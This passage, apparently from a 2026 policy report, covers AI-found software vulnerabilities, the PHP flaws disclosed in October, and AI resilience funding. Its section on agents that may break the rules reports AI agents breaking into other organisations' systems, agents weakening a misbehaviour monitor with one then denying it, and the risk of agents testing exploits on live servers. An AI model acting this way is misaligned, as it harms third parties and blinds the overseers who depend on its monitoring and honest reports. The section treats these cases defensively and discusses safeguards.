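Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Some partners with their own security staff repaired flaws quickly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

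Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on a few volunteers. Independent security firms examined 1,752 of the suspected flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the rating. Checking the findings took so much work that Anthropic had reported only a fraction of them by late May, and some maintainers had already asked it to slow down.

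The next table shows how far the open-source findings progressed toward repair. The May figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance. The November figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* and exclude duplicates and reports that Anthropic withdrew.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,083 |
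| Marked as fixed | 97 | 217 |
| Share fixed | 6.1% | 4.3% |

Maintainers fixed 120 more flaws in about 23 weeks, or roughly five a week. At that rate, fixing the 4,866 reported flaws still open in November would take about 18 years. This is the growing queue that Faghani modelled. It makes Anthropic's estimate of two weeks for a typical patch look less encouraging, because that estimate covers only finished repairs and leaves out the flaws that nobody has repaired yet.

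The total number of findings was much larger, at 37,966. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) contrasts this total with the 217 fixes and concludes that the project has overwhelmed maintainers. But Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can see only the open-source part. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly patches it, the repair never appears in Anthropic's public list. Microsoft's largest-ever update, in October, fixed more than 1,400 flaws, many of them apparently found with Claude, so it alone may contain more repairs than the entire list.

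VulnCheck's complaint about the maintainers' workload is harder to dismiss. On 8 October, Anthropic said it had more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for all findings, and it introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request findings and sort through them. Maintainers get reports sooner this way, but they have to check them, and they often have less time to do so than Anthropic.

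Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring files, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, six were of low severity and 19 were not vulnerabilities, though he still had to spend time checking them. Anthropic claimed that 94.2% of its findings were real. Stenberg's count and Anthropic's figure could both be right, because curl is only one project, and people have searched it so thoroughly that a larger share of new reports may be false alarms.

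### The October disclosures

In late October 2026, a run of serious security problems became public within a few days. Some people in online forums called it "Black October", according to The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?*. The table lists the main flaws of that month and others that PHP's developers fixed in November. Its sources are Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*, Sundararajan's *Black October* and Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities*.

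| Date | Flaw | AI's part in finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 17–20 October | Keys from eMudhra, an Indian company that certifies websites, were short enough to guess | "Possibly", according to eMudhra |
| 21 October | PHP's developers fixed two critical flaws that could let a stranger take over a web server | Confirmed by the researchers |
| By 22 October | GitLab, a tool for software developers, fixed a flaw rated 10 out of 10 | Probable |
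| By 22 October | Oracle fixed a flaw rated 9.1 in the Java language | Probable |
| 19 November | PHP's developers fixed 18 more flaws, seven of them critical | Confirmed for at least one |

The label also covers break-ins, such as one at LiteLLM, which connects software to AI models. Break-ins should be counted separately from newly disclosed flaws, which may not have been exploited.

The rise in disclosures is well supported. Google's threat researchers found that the monthly number of published flaws had doubled during the year, and VulnCheck also found a doubling. Opinions differ on what this means for security. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as no longer believing that people can patch all the bugs. In The Straits Times' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, Stenberg told Reuters that AI tends to find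 exotic flaws that criminals would struggle to use, and Matthew Prince of the infrastructure company Cloudflare predicted a couple of years of weekly alarms, followed by a safer internet. All three are informed, but Altman and Prince run companies that sell tools for the problem.

### One flaw from discovery to installation

Among websites whose server-side language outsiders can identify, about 70% use PHP. When PHP runs out of memory, it abandons its current task and jumps to a clean-up routine. One of the two flaws fixed on 21 October was that this routine treated data PHP was still building as complete. An attacker could use a carefully designed web request to exploit this flaw and run commands on the server without a password.

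| Stage | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Developers notice signs of the fault but agree on no repair | 2024 to 11 August 2026 | About two years |
| Researchers report a working attack, and the team prepares a patch | 11 August to 21 October | 71 days |
| News of the flaws leaks before the patch is out | 20 to 21 October | 23 hours |
| Owners install the patch | From 21 October | Hours to weeks, or never |

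The longest delay began before anyone knew the fault was dangerous. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* gives the fullest account. In 2024, a developer working through the results of an outside audit saw signs of the memory problem. Nobody had a way to exploit it, so the security team dealt with clearer problems first. Every proposed repair also had drawbacks, which for some included the risk of breaking existing programs or giving attackers a new way to knock websites offline. The team wanted everyone to agree on a repair, could not settle on one, and repeatedly put the work aside. The PHP Foundation has since called this a structural failure and is changing its rules so that a majority can decide.

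That delay ended when AI helped to prove that the fault was dangerous. Calif began its audit on 30 July and reported a working attack on 11 August, though one consultant notes that a human at Calif decided where the model should look. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause on the same day. The repair then became the team's top priority, but it still took ten weeks. The security company Wiz reported another route of attack on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September. A patch rushed out in August might have blocked the first attack but missed the later ones. Many AI-written patches in the PatchBench tests had this problem, blocking one attack but missing others.

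AI helped the team confirm reports and group those with a common cause, but according to the PHP Foundation, a person made every decision and worked on every patch. Since July, the foundation's security team had also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

The patch was due to be published on 22 October at 14:00 UTC. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) describes how that plan failed. At about 15:00 on 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to spread online, and the PHP team brought the release forward by a day. Half an hour after it announced the change, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. At 07:41 on 21 October, the security company Chainguard released software containing the repair, more than six hours before the new release time. Anyone could then compare the old and new versions to see what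 had changed. Chainguard's chief executive defended the decision, saying he had consulted other researchers and given the fix to everybody rather than only to customers.

Secrecy may have failed even earlier. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* reports that Amazon found an attempt to use the flaws against one of its decoy servers on 17 October. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of them. The details could have leaked, or someone else could have found the flaws independently.

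AI has changed patch installation less than any other stage. In IO+'s *PHP vulnerabilities expose the risks of hidden dependencies* (2026), Georgios Smaragdakis, a cybersecurity professor at Delft, said that more than four million servers use PHP and that an estimated 60 to 70% run versions too old for regular security updates. The owners of these servers may have to upgrade PHP first, which can break websites that depend on the old version. Even when a patch is ready, he said, an organisation can take weeks to install it. Some owners don't know they use PHP because they bought an online shop without asking what it was written in.

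### The cost of hurrying

Before the patch was released, national cybersecurity agencies advised organisations to consider disconnecting systems they could not patch promptly, and many took systems offline. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* lists London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia among the sites that went offline. Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its guidance on the flaws.

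These closures were deliberate, and for a site that holds tax records, a day offline is better than a break-in. The lost service is still a downside of disclosure, and defenders will face it more often if serious flaws keep appearing at this rate.

A hurried patch can also do damage. In April, a faulty Microsoft security update could make some Windows servers restart repeatedly, and Microsoft had to issue a second update to fix it. Nobody has linked that mistake to AI. Such faults are why careful administrators test patches before installing them, and Japan's national response centre recommended testing even the PHP patch. More frequent patches leave less time for testing, and Oracle has already moved from quarterly to monthly security updates.

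### Who could protect themselves

After the PHP patch came out, how long server owners had to wait for it depended heavily on which intermediaries there were between the PHP team and the server. The table combines information from PHP's *News Archive* (2026), Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) and ITPro's account.

| Who | What they could get |
|---|---|
| Linux distributors and companies that support old versions | The patch, before its public release |
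| Cloudflare customers, including free ones | Filters against the known attacks, by 21 October |
| Owners of a server with a supported version | The patch, at 14:00 UTC on 21 October |
| Customers who share a host's server | The patch, once the host installed it |
| Users of one volunteer-run software repository | No update that day |
| Owners with PHP 7.4, 8.0 or 8.1 and no support company | Repaired source code, which they had to build themselves |

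Cloudflare's filters show how one well-staffed company can protect many small websites without their owners having to do anything. But a filter blocks only attacks that somebody has described, so the owners still needed the patch.

Access to a leading model did not make up for a lack of people. PHP's maintainers could use both Mythos and Daybreak Red, but Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* puts the foundation's staff at one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. In May, The PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant that paid for a new security team. Laravel News' *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team* reports that the team's leader has a full-time post for six months. Mozilla, which also had access to Anthropic's Mythos but had far more engineers, fixed 271 flaws in time for a single release.

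The contrast is suggestive, but Mozilla and PHP differ in other ways too. Mozilla sends updates directly to its users' browsers and controls most of what those updates might break, whereas PHP's developers have to worry about breaking millions of programs they have never seen.

### Few confirmed break-ins

Three weeks after the PHP patch, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through firewalls whose control pages were open to the internet. Infosecurity Magazine later described more serious attacks, dating back to 30 October, on Check Point security equipment. The intruders installed back doors and destructive tools.

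The warnings, patches and closures may well have prevented a disaster, but they may not be the only reason for the low number. The flaws were also difficult to exploit. Modern systems place a program's code at random positions in memory, so an attack that works on one server often fails on the next, and many of the published attack programs did not work reliably. Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed.

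The servers that nobody patched could help separate these explanations. If most of them escaped too, patching explains little of the result. Researchers would have to account for differences between owners, since those who patched on the first day probably also hid the control page and chose a decent password.

Project Glasswing has the same problem. Anthropic chose organisations that build important software, and many of them already had large security teams, so they might suffer fewer break-ins than other organisations next year even without Mythos. When it expanded the programme, Anthropic could have learned more by admitting qualified applicants in random order and comparing the repairs and break-ins of those admitted with those of applicants still waiting.

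No one can observe what would have happened if defenders had left the PHP flaw alone. Two teams reported the same cause on the same day, and a third reported a related attack within two weeks. This suggests that current models had made the flaw fairly easy to find, so criminals might soon have found it too. Rescorla's argument that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find looks weaker when both can search with similar models. If criminals would soon have found this one, the October disruption was probably better than leaving it alone.

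### Relying on agents that may break the rules

During 2026, AI developers' own agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. The models behind such agents are often the ones best able to find flaws, so defenders who chose a less capable model to avoid this problem would lose much of the benefit.

A defensive agent needs much of what an attacker would want. It reads the source code, learns which flaws are still unfixed, and may have to build a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. PHP's flaws stayed secret, or nearly so, for ten weeks, and an agent working on them could have done great harm by testing its attack on a live website. Even an agent with no hostile intent might do this if it pursued its task too eagerly and treated a real server as the most convincing place to run the test.

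Defenders can reduce this danger by giving the agent a copy of the program on a computer with no internet connection, no useful passwords and no way to publish anything. They should also prevent it from tampering with the monitoring. The Center for AI Safety reports that two OpenAI agents weakened a system meant to detect misbehaviour, and that one of them then denied doing so.

Human review is the other obvious safeguard, but it means choosing between speed and trust, as Cotra described. PHP requires a person to work on every patch, which is hard to sustain as the number of reports grows.

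It makes more sense to economise on reports than on patches. A false report wastes a maintainer's afternoon, and maintainers can protect themselves by limiting how many they accept. A bad patch to PHP, whether the model made a mistake or sabotaged it, would reach millions of servers through the updates their owners rely on for security.

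## What has been funded, and whether societies are more prepared

Funders have promised billions of dollars to protect society from the risks of AI, but have granted much less so far. The largest promises come from OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. It is hard to tell whether the money has made anyone safer, because researchers have only begun to work out how to measure preparedness.

### Pledges and grants

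A funder announces a sum, approves grants to particular organisations and then pays them, and these steps can be years apart.

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion across curing diseases and AI resilience. It gave no time frame, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* the following March, its board chair, Taylor, expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, including on jobs and community programmes. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would last at least 25 years, though the foundation plans to grow.

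The best figure for resilience alone comes from OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who heads that programme. In *Resilience in the age of AI* (June 2026), he wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. This is about 0.5 per cent of the shared pledge.

The foundation's actual grants grew quickly from a low base of $7.6 million in 2024. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), which relays a New York Times report on a tax filing, puts the 2025 total at about $41 million. Nearly all of that seems to have gone to community groups, since Observer (2026) reports $40.5 million in grants to 208 of them that year. In the eight months to December 2026, the foundation approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, so it reached its target for the year early, at least in approvals.

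Much of the billion went to other causes. The foundation announced $100 million for its first life sciences grants. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 community nonprofits that share $50 million. Together with the $130 million for resilience, these announcements come to about $405 million. Some of the remaining $595 million may also be for resilience, but the total doesn't show how much.

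OpenAI the company made its own $1 billion commitment in September 2026, separate from the foundation's $1 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes it as subsidised access to OpenAI's own security tools, along with training and technical support. It is for water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments, community banks and nonprofits, at first only in the United States. The two sums can't sensibly be added together, because the foundation's is money that recipients can spend on staff, while the company's is mostly a discount.

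Older funders work on a smaller scale. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, began its biosecurity work five years before Covid, according to its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. Grants in Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"* range from $43,484 for a retreat on the Biological Weapons Convention to $5.1 million for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The AI Safety Fund pools money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

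The clearest example from a public body is the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute created. OpenAI added $7.5 million in February 2026, bringing the total to more than £27 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

| Funder and programme | Date | Pledged | Granted or paid, where known | Purpose |
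|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, health and resilience | October 2025 | $25 billion, no time frame | Part of the next row | Curing diseases; AI resilience |
| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | March 2026 | At least $1 billion in a year | $1 billion approved, several hundred million paid | Health, jobs, resilience, communities |
| OpenAI Foundation, resilience only | June 2026 | More than $130 million, not yet final | Includes at least one grant of $17.2 million since announced | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people |
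| OpenAI, cyberdefence | September 2026 | $1 billion in subsidised tools, training and support | Not known | Protecting essential services |
| Alignment Project (UK) | Total as of February 2026 | More than £27 million | Not known | Research on making AI models safe |
| AI Safety Fund | Late 2023 | More than $10 million | Not known | Safety research and testing |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | Since about 2015 | No overall pledge | Individual grants, up to millions of dollars | Preventing and limiting pandemics |
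| Entrepreneur First, def/acc | By 2024 | Not known | Not known | Helping founders start defensive companies |

The $17.2 million grant went to SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for new diseases in wastewater and nasal swabs. Its method reads whatever genetic material is in a sample, so nobody has to decide beforehand which viruses to look for. This matters for engineered viruses, which may not match any known threat. SecureBio will use the money to get usable results three days after collecting a sample, instead of fourteen. Most of the improvement should come from transport, automation and faster data processing rather than new science. Its laboratory can already handle more than 80 samples a week but has processed well below that number because the supplies are expensive.

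If infections double every three days, a warning that comes eleven days sooner arrives when there are about a thirteenth as many cases. The grant lasts a year, though, and SecureBio says that protecting a whole country would take far more money. It hopes to show other funders, including governments, what such a system would cost and achieve.

Zaremba compares AI resilience to the fire departments, building codes and electrical testing laboratories that made earlier technologies safe. Fire departments have annual budgets and building codes are compulsory, whereas most of the funding here is temporary, voluntary or both. For example, DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a public programme much closer to the 2021 agenda than the Alignment Project is, ended in 2025.

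### What "resilience" now includes

The foundation's resilience programme covers more than the ability to withstand and recover from shocks. In March 2026, Taylor listed children and young people, biosecurity and the safety of AI models. By June, Zaremba had added cybersecurity. He also counted the economic effects of AI as part of the resilience agenda, although the foundation handles them in a separate programme.

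Other uses are wider still. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 projects on economic opportunity and "societal resilience". The projects share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models, according to Semafor. OpenAI put its biodefence access programme under the same heading.

It is reasonable to group these subjects because a school deciding whether pupils may use chatbots and a hospital deciding how to protect its network both have to adapt to AI that somebody else built. The foundation wants independent research on how AI affects young people's development and relationships, which could help the school. But the school and the hospital need different experts, and progress on one problem is almost no evidence of progress on the other.

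The programme's breadth makes spending on resilience hard to compare with the 2021 agenda. The foundation treats model safety as part of resilience, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues kept it separate from systemic safety. The programme therefore includes much of what the 2021 paper placed in its other three areas. It also covers biosecurity and young people, which the paper's systemic safety pages did not. The foundation's four initial areas do not include forecasting or advice for leaders, which made up half of the 2021 proposal.

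Cybersecurity is the only one of the foundation's four areas that clearly overlaps with systemic safety as the 2021 paper described it. If the foundation divided the $130 million equally among the four, which is only an assumption, about $33 million would go to cybersecurity, and even some of that might pay for security staff or equipment that uses no machine learning.

Labels can also lead to double counting. Good Ventures includes the grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in its biosecurity list but files it under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Someone adding up the grants for both subjects could count this $5.1 million twice.

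### When AI developers pay for the defences

The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's success. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in the company's equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) explained that the foundation would receive more equity once the company reached a valuation milestone.

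This gives the foundation a reason to prefer some defences to others. Air filters and software patches let AI development continue at full speed. Limits on development might protect people too, but a limit that reduced the value of the foundation's holdings by 10% would cost it about $17 billion, more than 120 times the resilience grants that Zaremba announced. The filters may still be well worth buying, but the concern is that the foundation will leave out measures that would slow development.

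OpenAI replies partly by pointing to the nonprofit's board, which governs the company and so can in principle put its mission before the share price. Paul Christiano, who thinks AI developers should probably slow down, joined the board in September 2026. His appointment is a good sign, though it doesn't show that the foundation would pay for work on a slowdown. Zaremba adds that safety work inside AI companies is not enough, and that society also needs independent institutions to test models.

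SecureBio tests a company's models and also takes money from that company's foundation, which makes independence difficult. It keeps the testing and the grant-funded work under separate leaders with separate budgets, and the grant can pay only for disease detection. SecureBio also says the grant places no limits on what any of its staff may research or publish.

These rules make it hard for the foundation to buy a favourable test result directly, but they do less to relieve the pressure of needing the next grant. If a harsh report on an OpenAI model might lead to colleagues losing their jobs, the evaluators may feel pressure to soften it even if nobody tells them to. Longer grants or a mixture of funders would reduce this pressure. Coefficient Giving has also supported SecureBio's detection work, although an early grant for it in Open Philanthropy's records was only $570,000, about a thirtieth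 of the new one.

OpenAI's cyberdefence commitment could benefit the company commercially. If OpenAI gives a water utility tools that list for $100,000 but cost $30,000 to provide, it can count $100,000 towards its billion-dollar commitment and may gain a customer who pays full price later. The utility may still be much safer, and OpenAI says it aims to make essential systems harder to attack and easier to repair. But a cash grant would let the utility choose a rival's tool or hire someone to install the patches it already has. The foundation's community fund works more like a cash grant, since its recipients may use any company's AI or none.

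OpenAI also invests in defensive companies. *OpenAI leads $15M investment in AI biosecurity startup* (2025), a blog post that cites Reuters, reports that OpenAI led a funding round for Red Queen Bio. Sam Altman and an OpenAI board member were due to receive shares in the start-up because of earlier investments in a related company. Neither took part in approving the deal, and board members without a conflict reviewed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended such investments by arguing that one of the best ways to deal with risk is "more technology". This is close to Buterin's view, but the argument carries less weight coming from Kwon because his company sells the technology.

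When OpenAI funds research, it usually gives up control over the results. In November 2026 it committed $2 million to a research network on AI and children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the teams keep control of their conclusions and may publish negative findings. These terms protect the findings, but OpenAI could still influence which questions the teams study. The Alignment Project limits OpenAI's influence further. The UK institute selects the projects through its existing process, which OpenAI says its money does not influence, and OpenAI contributes only about a fifth of the fund.

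There is a fair case for making developers pay. They profit from creating the risk, and Nielsen objected to d/acc because the market rewards safety too little. But developers can pay without choosing the recipients. A government could charge every large AI company a levy and let a public body award the grants. The levy would also raise money from companies that volunteer nothing. The public body would have its own biases and might move more slowly than SecureBio's new funder did.

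### Whether preparedness can be measured

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the evidence, calls current efforts to build resilience uneven and largely untested. Both criticisms fit the funding records. For example, OpenAI's cyberdefence programme started with American services, and SecureBio has not yet shown that its system can give a warning in three days.

In May 2026, researchers, AI developers and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including Dan Hendrycks, the first author of the 2021 agenda. They kept their earlier headings of risk assessment, development and control, and added societal resilience because the growing number of incidents had convinced them that prevention was not enough. Their priorities include patching critical infrastructure faster, sharing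 reports of serious cyber incidents and screening DNA orders worldwide.

They also concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If so, a larger research budget will achieve little unless companies and public bodies have stronger reasons to use those methods. The agreement is good evidence that experts now take resilience seriously, but it doesn't measure how resilient any country is.

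Testing AI models can't answer that question either. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that users can make a model more capable after its release by giving it more computing time, better tools or restricted data, and a developer can't test every combination beforehand. They therefore recommend resilience to complement rules for models and companies, since some dangerous uses will get past both kinds of rules.

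The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* tries to measure the society instead, in three parts. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that make harm more likely or worse. Coping capacity is what a society can do during a shock and just after it, and adaptive capacity covers longer-term changes that reduce the risk. For a biological attack, a crowded city would add to vulnerability, a stockpile of medicines to coping capacity, and a rule on screening DNA orders to adaptive capacity.

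The framework suggests indicators for each part that people can count or rate. The next table applies some of its cyber indicators to one risk, a serious flaw in widely used software, using October's PHP flaw as the example. The framework is designed mainly for countries but can be adapted to other groups, in this case everyone who runs PHP.

| Part | Some suggested indicators | Evidence from the PHP flaw |
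|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of attacks | More than four million servers use PHP |
| Coping capacity | Incident response; supply of security staff; share of systems patched | Agencies warned owners in advance, but an estimated 60 to 70% of servers ran versions too old for regular updates |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future staff; secure design; security standards | The PHP Foundation has a new security team and is changing how it approves repairs |

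This is more informative than the small number of confirmed break-ins. It suggests that PHP's maintainers are adapting, but that many of its users could not have installed the patch quickly, a problem that more money for finding flaws would not fix.

Combining the indicators into a single score would hide weaknesses in individual areas. Suppose one country scores 90 out of 100 for incident response, 90 for security staff and 15 for patching, while another scores 65 for all three. Both average 65. But if the patching score is the share of systems with the latest patch, 85% of the first country's systems are open to attack, compared with 35% of the second's.

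Some of the framework's indicators are also poor proxies for what they are supposed to measure. The proposed indicator for the supply of security professionals is the number of people in a country who use GitHub, a website for sharing code. Most programmers are not security specialists, and a specialist at a power company may have no reason to use GitHub.

The framework's developers tried it on Australia using public data. They found a detailed international index for health emergencies, but no cybersecurity index that published useful component scores, and much of the information was out of date. They identified weaknesses in areas including medical stockpiles and the share of government bodies that met core security requirements. But they could not say whether Australia was prepared enough, because they had no standard for "enough" and no comparable results for other countries. They call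 the framework a preliminary input to wider assessments.

The riskiest use the framework proposes is letting AI developers give less priority to a model's hacking abilities in countries that are resilient to cyberattacks. Attacks cross borders, so somebody in a well-defended country could use the model against a badly defended one. It would be safer to use the results to decide where help is needed than to justify relaxing safeguards.

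So far the framework covers only cyber, chemical and biological risks. A funder could not use it to judge the other half of the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, which deals with model safety and young people.

For the risks it does cover, response times may be the most useful measure. SecureBio's target of delivering a result within three days is easy to check. OpenAI's cyberdefence programme could likewise record how long participating utilities take to install critical updates. Admitting applicants in random order, as Anthropic could have done with Project Glasswing, would help outsiders see whether the subsidised tools had made a difference.
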